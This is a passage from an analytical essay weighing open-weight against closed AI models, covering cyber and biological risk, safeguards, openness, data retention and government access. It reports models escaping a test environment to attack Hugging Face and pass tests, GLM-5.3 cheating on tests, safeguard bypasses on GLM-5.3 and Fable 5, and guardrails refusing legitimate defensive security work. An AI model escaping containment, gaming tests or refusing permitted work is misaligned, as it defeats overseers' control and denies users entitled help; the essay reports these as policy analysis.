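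The reassuring distance from the frontier in these results didn't last long. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find software flaws. By Z.ai's own figures, reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of finding known flaws, and trailed only those two at writing exploits among the models Z.ai compared. Z.ai first gave it to selected security partners and held back the weights for two weeks. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under a license that lets almost anyone use them.

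In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. They found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at this. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude with its safeguards on. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though it can also help defenders.

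Anthropic sells a competing product, so outside figures are useful. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 slightly further behind than a comparison with Mythos Preview alone would suggest. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports 50 successful exploits in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3, against 56 for Mythos Preview. The claim about capability seems sound, but the claim about Claude's safeguards needs more caution because the report that led Washington to block Fable 5 was about someone getting past them.

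Blanco also reports the best reply to Anthropic's warning, which comes from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. Lambert observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out, and he thinks this weakens the case for a ban. This is some evidence for his view, but a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

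The evidence on alignment, the other part of Amodei's second fear, doesn't count against open models in particular. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 violated instructions in some of the company's tests and cheated to get correct answers. Closed models have done worse, as Hugging Face discovered in July. But a company can withdraw a closed model that misbehaves, which it can't do with an open one.

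### Why biology may be worse

Amodei's strongest argument for caution is about disease. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic-scale weapon. Defending against it would take years even in the best case. He gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop and deliver Covid-19 vaccines.

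If he is right, the few months by which open models trail closed ones matter much less in biology than in computing. A software company that learns of a flaw can write a fix and send it out over the internet, so a six-month head start helps a lot. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues say they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But six months would not be enough to vaccinate the world against a new virus.

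The evidence that open models have reached this point is thin. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive questions about biology and found that it answered more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. But CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the lab. That finding is about leading models generally, and it doesn't show that a person with bad intentions and little training could carry out the work.

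Together, these findings suggest that expert-level help will reach open models some months after it appears in closed ones, and that the open models may refuse less. They don't show that anyone could make a weapon with that help, and Amodei doesn't claim that they do. He says that rigorous testing before release should settle the matter. Testing afterwards would probably help little, since nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

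### Safeguards that could survive a download

Much of this dispute would go away if developers could build safeguards that users couldn't remove, but the protections Z.ai announced for GLM-5.3 fall far short of that. Baptista and Chen report that the company had systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring work only on a service that somebody controls, and users can often undo the training.

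A more promising approach would be to train the model without dangerous abilities, or to confine them to a part of the weights that the developer can leave out, so that a user has nothing to restore. Amodei mentions recent research by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as a possible way to make open models safer, though he gives no results. UK AISI says no current approach guarantees safety, but several, especially in combination, could meaningfully reduce the risk.

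Hacking skills will probably be harder to leave out of a released model than knowledge of biology. A dissident who wants to make a leaflet and a website doesn't need a model that knows how to alter a virus, but she does want one that is good at programming, and such a model already has some of the skills needed to find flaws in other people's programs.

Hedlin wants the US government to make safer open models a national priority, because otherwise it will leave their development to China. Safer open models would be the best outcome for activists, who would keep their private assistant without the abilities that frighten Amodei. Nobody has yet shown that such a model is possible near the frontier.

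### Whether defenders need the same weights

The industry letter accepts that attackers will use advanced AI but draws the opposite conclusion from Amodei's. It argues that defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks, and that open weights let many teams find and repair flaws. It also warns that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure".

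Amodei rejects the idea that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, or that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. The letter is slightly more careful than the view he rejects, saying that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. But it gives no evidence on whether defenders or attackers gain more, and it doesn't mention biology, the example that worries Amodei most.

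Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, gave the letter's supporters a real case a week before the letter came out. It describes how a swarm of AI agents broke in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend. The company's own AI tools helped detect the intrusion. To find out what the intruders had done, its staff wanted to use a model to go through a log of more than 17,000 events.

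Hugging Face's staff first tried frontier models from commercial providers. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and did in hours what would usually have taken days. This also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials in-house. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that Hugging Face had since named Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that refused much of the work.

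When Hugging Face published its account of the attack, it didn't know that OpenAI's models were responsible. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model when the models found a flaw in their testing environment, escaped, and attacked Hugging Face to get information that would help them pass the tests. The most striking AI-driven attack of the summer therefore came from closed models inside a company that was supposed to control them.

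Sacks concluded that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security." Hugging Face was more careful, saying that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models and advising other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes the same problem at another company, where Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused requests for defensive security work from the writer's own team.

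These cases support the letter's point that a defender with an open model can get help that a closed one refuses, without sending secrets to an outside company. This also applies to the activist looking for spyware on her phone. But the cases provide little evidence about which side gains more overall, since the attacker might have had an open model too. Closed companies could also avoid some of the refusals by approving defenders in advance. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already require organizations to register for the models that are best at writing exploits. Registration would still not have kept Hugging Face's credentials in-house.

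Hugging Face got what it needed from GLM-5.2, a model several months behind the frontier. This suggests that a defender doesn't always need the strongest weights, and that delaying the release of those weights might hurt defenders less than the letter implies.

Some security writers think the argument about release has come too late. Uren (2026) takes a joint warning in June from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that the agencies no longer believe they can keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, takes the danger from open models very seriously and expects criminals to use them for fraud as well as break-ins, but he too wants to move on from trying to deny attackers access. This is persuasive for hacking, because the weights of GLM-5.3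 are already public and American restraint would not have kept them private. It is much less persuasive for biology, where the worst abilities may not have been published yet and could still be withheld.

Caution also has drawbacks. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that holding open models back because of uncertain risks would leave everyone relying on a handful of firms. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones, and that American rules penalizing them would give other countries the lead in open models. The effect on Gladstein's activists would depend on which models were restricted. If a rule held back only the few strongest, the activists could keep using the models they have now, which he said in July were all they needed.

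### The groups that want a pause

Gladstein complains that groups seeking a ban or a pause ignore open weights, but he names no group and cites no proposal. His claim can only be checked against those groups' own plans.

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July and signed by 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, gives the case for caution a little support. Its core request is for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). That request doesn't mention open weights, but the signatories build AI rather than campaign to stop it, and they include Amodei, who had published his views on open weights the day before.

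A group that wants to stop companies from training more powerful models might have good reason to leave the distinction out, since the pause would apply whatever the companies planned to do with the weights. The pause also wouldn't affect existing open models, so Gladstein's dissident could keep using hers. But the distinction would matter for enforcement, because anyone with published weights can train them further without starting from scratch. Anyone seriously proposing a pause would therefore have to say whether companies could keep publishing weights during it, and activists who depend on open models would have good reason to ask.

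## The case that open weights do not by themselves give the public power

Companies can stop publishing weights even if nobody pauses AI development. The activists Gladstein works with can download a model only after somebody has paid to train it and decided to give it away. Some critics who share his distrust of the big AI companies therefore doubt his claim that open models "move power from corporations to the public".

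Gladstein is mostly concerned with the power to use AI, while these critics are more concerned with who decides what gets built. A dissident with a model on her laptop can use it without anyone's permission, which ChatGPT's users can't do. But she has no say in what goes into the next model, or in whether its maker releases it.

### What a download leaves out

An open-weight release usually lacks the training data and the complete training code. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024), an article for the legal-affairs site Lawfare, compares this to having a cake without knowing exactly what the baker put in it.

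Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model, for example to write better in her own language, but she can't retrain it from scratch or change its basic design. Nobel and colleagues argue that even a brilliant outside engineer couldn't have used Meta's Llama 2 to build something like Llama 3, because Meta hadn't released the training data. By contrast, programmers who dislike the direction of an ordinary open-source project can copy its source code and develop it differently, as Apple did when it built part of macOS on free software from Berkeley.

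This somewhat overstates the limits on outsiders. Perplexity retrained a DeepSeek model, and a developer can distill an open model without seeing its training data. But both methods take money and expertise, and neither reveals what data the original model was trained on.

| What a user can do | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it on her own machine | No | Yes, if the machine is powerful enough | Yes, if the machine is powerful enough |
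| Fine-tune it | Only if the developer offers this | Yes | Yes |
| Find out what it learned from | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Rebuild it from scratch | No | No | Yes, with enough computing power |

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. OSI's *Openness Made All of This Possible* sums up that definition as the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system. A developer has to provide the weights, the complete code and detailed information about the training data, but doesn't necessarily have to publish the data. Stanford HAI similarly accepts either the data or an account of it thorough enough for outsiders to audit.

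Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the "data recipe" that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) definition asks for. Permission to use the models is less of a problem. OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have an OSI-approved license. People may legally do almost anything with these models, but they lack what they would need to reproduce them.

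James Landay, the director of Stanford HAI, calls releasing only a model's weights "open distribution". He thinks open weights are progress, and he agrees with the instinct behind the industry letter that Gladstein cites. But he says open weights only let people run a model, while open source would also let them judge whether to trust it and build on it. Without the training data, researchers can't properly study how it shaped the model's cultural assumptions or how fairly the model represents different groups.

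This matters to a dissident who asks about her own country's history. She can test a model for censorship by asking it hundreds of questions and comparing its answers with another model's. But if she finds a slanted answer, she may not be able to tell whether the maker added the slant or it came from biased training text. Full openness would help with that, but it would not keep her prompts any more private than open weights do.

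### The models that are fully open

Some models are fully open. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich released this model, Apertus, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, has published the data and code behind its OLMo models, and the research group EleutherAI did the same for an earlier family, Pythia.

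These models are much smaller than the leading open-weight ones. The largest Apertus model in that first release had 70 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to Stanford HAI, or forty times as many. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but anyone who insists on full openness will probably have to accept a weaker assistant. So for now, Gladstein has a practical reason to settle for open weights.

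Few people could use the recipe even if they had it. The Swiss consortium needed supercomputers to train Apertus, and a human-rights group that downloaded all the data and code would need similar machines to retrain it. Full openness mainly gives power to universities, governments and other companies. Activists would benefit indirectly, because more institutions could check the model or continue developing it if its makers stopped. Landay wants universities to build leading-edge systems because they can work on longer timelines than companies and don't need every project to make money.

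Some communities have found a cheaper way to control the technology they use. Mozilla also describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a license that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. The people who use these models also decide what goes into them. But a speech model for one language is a much smaller project than a general assistant that can write software and plan a campaign.

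### Who decides what comes next

Scott (2026) makes the most radical version of this criticism in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, an opinion piece for the left-wing site Truthout. He argues that an open-weight release gives people access to a corporate product but no ownership of it or control over how companies and governments use it. He points out that NVIDIA dominates the market for advanced AI chips, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead in cloud computing. All four have signed the industry letter in favor of open weights. Publishing a model also does nothing for the workers, many of them in poorer countries, who label its training data and often have to look at traumatic material.

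Scott doesn't think full open source would solve this, because the chips, data centers and electricity would stay in the same hands. He also thinks open weights help large institutions more than individuals, because institutions have the machines, private data and specialists to make the most of the weights. Mozilla's survey of developers gives him some support. Of 1,411 respondents, 27% named the high cost of infrastructure or computing as an obstacle, more than named any other, and 23% named the complexity of deploying, hosting or scaling a model.

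Scott asks for more than Gladstein promises, though. Dissidents have long used printing presses, telephones and laptops without any say in the companies that made them. Scott acknowledges that open weights may give researchers and organizations in the Global South "some genuine independence" from commercial services, which is most of what Gladstein's activists want.

His point about dependence is harder to dismiss, because new open models come from a few companies and state-backed laboratories with their own reasons for releasing them. In 2024 Nobel and colleagues worried that Meta would control how open AI developed. They compared Meta to Google, whose open-source Chromium project underlies several rival browsers and lets Google shape much of the web.

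Meta didn't keep that position. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of the eight. Meta's control over the next Llama hadn't stopped other companies from overtaking it. An activist can switch to another maker's model fairly easily, but she still depends on at least one company continuing to find it worthwhile to give away an expensive product.

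### NVIDIA as an ally

Jensen Huang, the ally whom Gladstein praises by name, runs a company with a good commercial reason to support open weights. AsiaOne's *Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront in Washington* (2026), a Reuters story, explains that open models spread demand for NVIDIA's chips beyond a handful of leading AI developers. That broader demand has become more important because some of NVIDIA's biggest customers are developing their own chips, according to CTech's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*.

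NVIDIA's profit motive may make it a more reliable ally for activists than a company acting out of kindness, but its interest in open models could fade if closed ones brought in more chip sales. It profits whenever people run models on its chips, whether or not the prompts are private. It also does business with Anthropic and OpenAI, so it doesn't depend on open models succeeding.

NVIDIA has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, where most people get open models. It announced the $12.93 billion deal on 3 September 2026. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, writes that more than 18 million people use the platform and that it holds more than 3 million models. NVIDIA has released over 500 models there. Huang promises that Hugging Face will accept models from every maker and that nobody will have to use NVIDIA's chips.

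These promises matter partly because Hugging Face had been fairly neutral. Three of NVIDIA's rivals, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, had backed its most recent funding round (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face*, 2026). In late October Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give NVIDIA control of a "fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether NVIDIA could use the platform to hurt competitors. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, adds that NVIDIA was also in talks to buy Reflection AI, which makes open models, or increase its investment in the company.

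NVIDIA and Hugging Face still hope to complete NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027, if regulators allow it, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (4 December 2026). If the talks with Reflection also ended in a takeover, NVIDIA would own a maker of open models and the main library where people find them. It already makes the chips that many of these models run on.

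### Eleven days without Huang

*‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 12 November NVIDIA announced Huang's resignation, effective immediately. News reports had said he had extramarital affairs, one of them with a woman suspected of spying for the Chinese government. On 17 November the board ruled out his return, but six days later it voted unanimously to bring him back. The board said that senior US officials had provided input and that it was confident his return posed no risk to national security.

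The episode worried some supporters of open weights. Luther Lowe of Y Combinator, which funds startups, told Reuters that political trouble for Huang and NVIDIA "could be a harbinger for a crackdown on open weights". People familiar with the matter told Reuters that President Trump and Vice President Vance had intervened to get Huang reinstated, partly because they saw him as the protector of American open-weight models. The White House didn't comment on that connection.

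Huang's departure probably threatened NVIDIA's influence more than its business. When he left, the chair said he expected the company's product plans to continue uninterrupted, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has since said that the changes at NVIDIA did not derail the sale. But the analyst Nick Patience said the company had been "governed around one person", who was also its main channel to Washington and Beijing. Even if a finance chief could keep selling chips, she couldn't easily take over Huang's relationship with the president.

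A freedom movement should be uneasy about depending on the relationship between NVIDIA and Hugging Face. Gladstein expects big AI companies to give in to governments, and he has given no reason to think a chipmaker with customers around the world would behave differently. A government could press NVIDIA to have Hugging Face remove a model or block a country, much as WP Engine blocked the Human Rights Foundation's site in Russia.

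If Hugging Face removed a model, people who already had the weights could keep running it and pass copies to others, so in that respect the danger is smaller than with a closed service. Running a model on an NVIDIA chip also doesn't by itself give NVIDIA access to the prompts. NVIDIA could make new models harder to get, but it couldn't use Hugging Face to read a protest plan on an activist's laptop.

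### Old weights keep working

The best reply to this criticism is that no one can take back open weights that users have already downloaded. A company can withdraw a closed model overnight, as happened when Washington blocked Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A dissident's assistant running on a downloaded open model would keep working even if every developer stopped publishing new ones. The Open Source Initiative points out that users can keep a particular version of a model and run it without an internet connection. It therefore opposes restrictions on open weights, even though it considers them incomplete.

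But the model would become outdated. It would lack information about events after its training, such as a new protest law or a new kind of spyware. Its user could supply some of this herself or let an agent search for it, but it would be harder for her to make up for the improvement in everyone else's models. Using tests by the evaluator METR, Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can manage has been doubling about every 3.9 months. Length here means the time a skilled person would need for the task. If that continued, a new open model could handle tasks roughly eight times as long as a year-old one could.

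How much this matters depends on what she needs. If today's open models are sufficient, as Gladstein thought in July, she could use a saved copy to write leaflets and build websites for years. But if the government kept getting better models while its opponents had only their saved ones, the opponents would gradually return to the disadvantage Gladstein illustrated with the typewriter.

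## Who can read or cut off a conversation with a closed AI service

An activist could use ChatGPT or Claude, which their makers keep up to date, instead of a saved model that slowly becomes outdated. Gladstein rules them out over privacy and access, and the companies' own policies and reports help show how far he is right.

### From the keyboard to the server

Suppose the woman in Gladstein's opening scene types her protest plan into ChatGPT. Her browser encrypts the message on its way to OpenAI, so her internet provider can tell that she is using ChatGPT but can't read the plan. OpenAI's servers then decrypt the message so that the model can answer, which gives OpenAI a readable copy.

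A company that runs an AI agent would receive more than the user's plan. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarizes a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies, academics and civil-society groups. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights organization, pointed out that a government can't necessarily get everything an agent accesses, because that depends on whether the company keeps the data and can link it to a particular user.

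### What the companies keep

ChatGPT keeps an ordinary chat until the user deletes it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from her account at once. OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from her identity or has to keep it for security or legal reasons. "Temporary" chats don't appear in her history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days. If ChatGPT has saved an uploaded file separately, such as her list of volunteers, deleting the chat doesn't delete the file.

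Anthropic promises to remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but its *How long do you store my data?* lists longer periods for some chats. If a user lets the company train on her chats, it may keep a version without her identity for up to five years. If an automated safety system flags a chat as breaking the rules, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the system's scores for up to seven.

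Organizations can sometimes arrange for an AI company to store nothing, which the industry calls zero data retention. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who previously had such an arrangement. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that the company can detect some attacks only by comparing many requests. This is a reasonable argument about hackers, but the policy means a human-rights group can't use the strongest Claude models without leaving a record for a month.

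Courts can also override a company's promise to delete. In 2025, during a copyright lawsuit by the New York Times and others, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations indefinitely, including ones users had deleted. The order covered the free plan and most paid ones, but not the Enterprise and Edu plans or customers with zero data retention. OpenAI fought it, and the obligation ended on 26 September 2025. According to an October update to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the company was still storing some user data dating from April to September 2025, though none from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or Britain. It said only a small legal and security team could see the data and that nobody else would get it "at this time".

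If a Thai activist deleted a conversation in June 2025, a copy may have survived because of a dispute between two American companies. She couldn't have planned for this, though there is no sign that anyone used such a copy against her.

### Who reads it inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI both use software to look for misuse, and people may read what it flags. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. Trained reviewers then read flagged conversations in context, along with any relevant pattern of earlier behavior. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on for a deeper investigation. If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI tells the police, even if the user never spelled out a target, a method and a time.

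A plan for a peaceful march shouldn't meet that standard. But the software could easily flag words like "police line" and "blockade", and a reviewer may then have to read the plan to see that it doesn't.

OpenAI says authorized staff and outside contractors may read ChatGPT conversations for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user who asks for support, to handle legal matters, and to improve the models. Users can opt out of only the last. The company restricts and logs this access, but it also asks people to "not enter sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used", which is close to Gladstein's advice about protest plans.

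Anthropic's published rules for the business customers who lost zero data retention sound stricter. By default, none of its staff can read these customers' stored conversations. A few approved reviewers can open one in some cases, such as when software flags it, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. The rules don't cover the consumer plans that a lone dissident would probably use.

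Logging access to data and limiting it to small teams make it harder for an insider to steal data, but can't always prevent it. In 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, which wanted information about its critics' accounts. Gladstein gives no example of insider spying at an AI company, but a record of what activists are planning would be more useful to a spy than most Twitter accounts.

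### What governments have asked for

Gladstein cites OpenAI's transparency page as his evidence that AI companies give in to governments to protect their business. The companies' reports do show that they hand over data. The figures below, from OpenAI and Anthropic, cover July to December 2025, the latest period for which both reported how many requests they answered with data.

| Type of request | OpenAI received | OpenAI gave data | Anthropic received | Anthropic gave data |
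|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account details, such as name, email and payments | 224 | 146 (65%) | 20 | 7 (35%) |
| Conversations and files | 75 | 62 (83%) | 2 | 2 (100%) |
| Emergencies | 10 | 1 (10%) | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI disclosed the content of 84 accounts in those six months, a tiny number for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but a government that asked for conversations usually got some. Anthropic's numbers are too small to draw many conclusions about how it usually responds. Anthropic also received seven requests to preserve data from 29 accounts while an agency sought the legal authority to see it.

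OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 requests for account details, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests between January and June 2026, about two and a half times the total for the previous half-year. It doesn't include the share that OpenAI answered.

Companies report American national-security demands separately, and the law lets them publish the numbers only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 demands for the second half of 2025. Anthropic, which publishes its figure after a year's delay, reported between 0 and 99 for 2024.

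Neither company's report lists requests by country, so readers can't tell whether Iran, India or Thailand made any, or whether a company complied to protect its business there. Gladstein's source therefore supports his claim that OpenAI complies with many requests, but not his explanation of why. Even a list of countries might miss some cases, because a foreign government can ask the United States to get the data for it, and OpenAI then receives an American demand.

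### What Iran, India and Thailand could demand

OpenAI's (2026) rules for government requests require American authorities to have a US warrant or its equivalent before they can get a conversation. Foreign governments usually have to go through their own diplomats or justice ministry, often under a mutual legal assistance treaty, in which two countries agree to collect evidence for each other. But "in some cases" OpenAI may answer a foreign order directly, if a company in that country would have to obey it and disclosure is consistent with US law, international human-rights norms and OpenAI's own policies.

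Iran has the least legal power of the three. It has no such treaty or diplomatic relations with the United States, and American sanctions make ordinary business with Iran nearly impossible. OpenAI would have good reason to refuse an Iranian order. The Iranian police would have a better chance of reading the dissident's saved chats if they hacked her account or seized her unlocked phone.

India and Thailand both have treaties with the United States that let their prosecutors ask for conversations, but an American judge would still have to approve a search warrant. That should protect a Thai activist accused of insulting the monarchy, which is a serious crime in Thailand but lawful speech in the United States. India has more influence than Thailand because OpenAI and Anthropic have announced offices there. A government can pressure a company without a treaty by fining its local office, threatening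 its staff or blocking its service.

Much then depends on whether OpenAI judges that an order respects human rights. The company says it tells users before it discloses their data, except when the law forbids this or in exceptional circumstances such as an emergency. Anthropic makes a similar promise and says it challenges requests that are too broad. A warning might give an activist time to hire a lawyer or leave the country, but a company under a gag order would not be able to warn her.

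The US government doesn't face these obstacles, because OpenAI and Anthropic have to obey US courts. This matters to the American groups discussed earlier, which worry about their own government.

### Chats that reached the police

Red Hot Cyber (2025) reported in October on the first known US warrant for an AI developer's data about specific prompts. Undercover agents were looking for the administrator of a child-abuse site. The suspect told them he used ChatGPT and described some of his prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a Star Trek character. The Department of Homeland Security then used the warrant to ask OpenAI who had typed them.

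Abdalla regards that request as properly limited but warns that governments could misuse the technique. Instead of requesting a known suspect's messages, as they ordinarily do, the police ask who wrote particular words. A government could try the same thing with a memorable slogan from an anonymous leaflet, without knowing the name of anyone in the movement.

Chat records are becoming routine evidence in court. Racovsky (2026), in *ChatGPT como testigo*, cites a Washington Post count of at least 12 such cases in the US in two years. ForkLog explains that legal privilege covers what people tell a doctor or lawyer but not what they tell a chatbot. OpenAI responds to valid demands from civil litigants as well as prosecutors (OpenAI, 2026), so a businessman suing an activist for defamation could at least try to get her data.

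OpenAI sometimes reports users to law enforcement without waiting for a request. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company announced the total without saying which countries were involved or how many arrests followed. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck) describes a Florida man who, according to police, had repeatedly told ChatGPT since March that he planned to rape and murder his former girlfriend. OpenAI contacted the FBI, which alerted the local police in May, and they arrested him.

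In the other case, Brazilian police accused a farmer of discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. His lawyer complains that investigators received only the man's questions and not ChatGPT's replies.

Few people would object to OpenAI reporting either man. But the Brazilian case shows that a conversation can pass from OpenAI to a foreign government that didn't ask for it. Once the FBI has the information, OpenAI no longer decides who else gets it.

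No confirmed case has turned up of a government obtaining a dissident's conversations from OpenAI or Anthropic and using them against her, but such cases could go unreported. A gag order can keep a company from telling the user, police have little reason to reveal how they learned of a protest, and a frightened activist may not want publicity. Gladstein writes in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* that sensitive information "could be delivered directly into the hands of the authorities". The policies and the criminal cases show that authorities could obtain such information, but "directly" leaves out several steps at which a company or a judge might refuse.

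In the clearest political case, OpenAI exposed a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. Its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, described how the company had banned him and how his chats revealed a large covert campaign to influence opinion. Activists may be glad that OpenAI caught him, but its staff pieced together his political work from his conversations and made it public, and only the company's policies keep them from doing the same to a dissident.

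### Who can open an account

Gladstein's claim that closed models generally require a credit card is too broad. ChatGPT and Claude both have free plans that a student in Bangkok can use without a bank account. He also gives no source for his figure of "billions" of people shut out.

He is closer to the truth about the strongest models and about agents. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model as available to paying subscribers and to developers, who pay $8 for every million tokens (words or parts of words) it reads and $40 for every million it writes. An agent that read a million tokens of documents and wrote 100,000 would cost about $12. That is cheap compared with an employee, but someone without an international card may be unable to pay it.

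The Iranian in Gladstein's scene would face an obstacle before she needed a payment card, because OpenAI and Anthropic have long left Iran, China and Russia off the lists of countries they serve. She would have to disguise her location and probably borrow a foreign phone number, and the company could close her account if it noticed. Gladstein's argument would be stronger if he began with those exclusions, since a free plan doesn't help someone in a country the company doesn't serve.

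Identity checks can also attach a legal name to the account. HRF's *AI and Individual Rights Newsletter* criticizes OpenAI for starting to require government-issued identification from users of its latest models through the API, the connection that lets other software use a model. Some users also reported having to scan their faces. Customizable harnesses usually reach closed models through the API, so the check mainly affects people building the kinds of tools HRF promotes.

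A phone number can also identify someone, because many countries, including India and Thailand, require people to register SIM cards under their own names. OpenAI doesn't let users unlink a number from their account. It removes the number 30 days after a user permanently deletes the account, unless it had disabled the account for breaking the rules.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

The most dramatic loss of access so far came from a US export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June 2026, Mythos 5 with fewer restrictions. On 12 June, the government ordered it to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the order gave no details of the security concern.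 The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* calls it the first export control aimed at particular AI models rather than at chips.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone. Activists who used Claude lost the best version but could still use Anthropic's other models.

A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws and write the same code. About 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order. On 13 June, while Fable 5 was unavailable, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and cited the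 ban as proof that nobody could rely on American models.

The government eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). It lifted those on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) put the interruption at 18 days and quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, and promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

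In those weeks, OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Restricts Access to Latest AI Models at US Government Request*, the company called this a "short-term step" toward wider availability.

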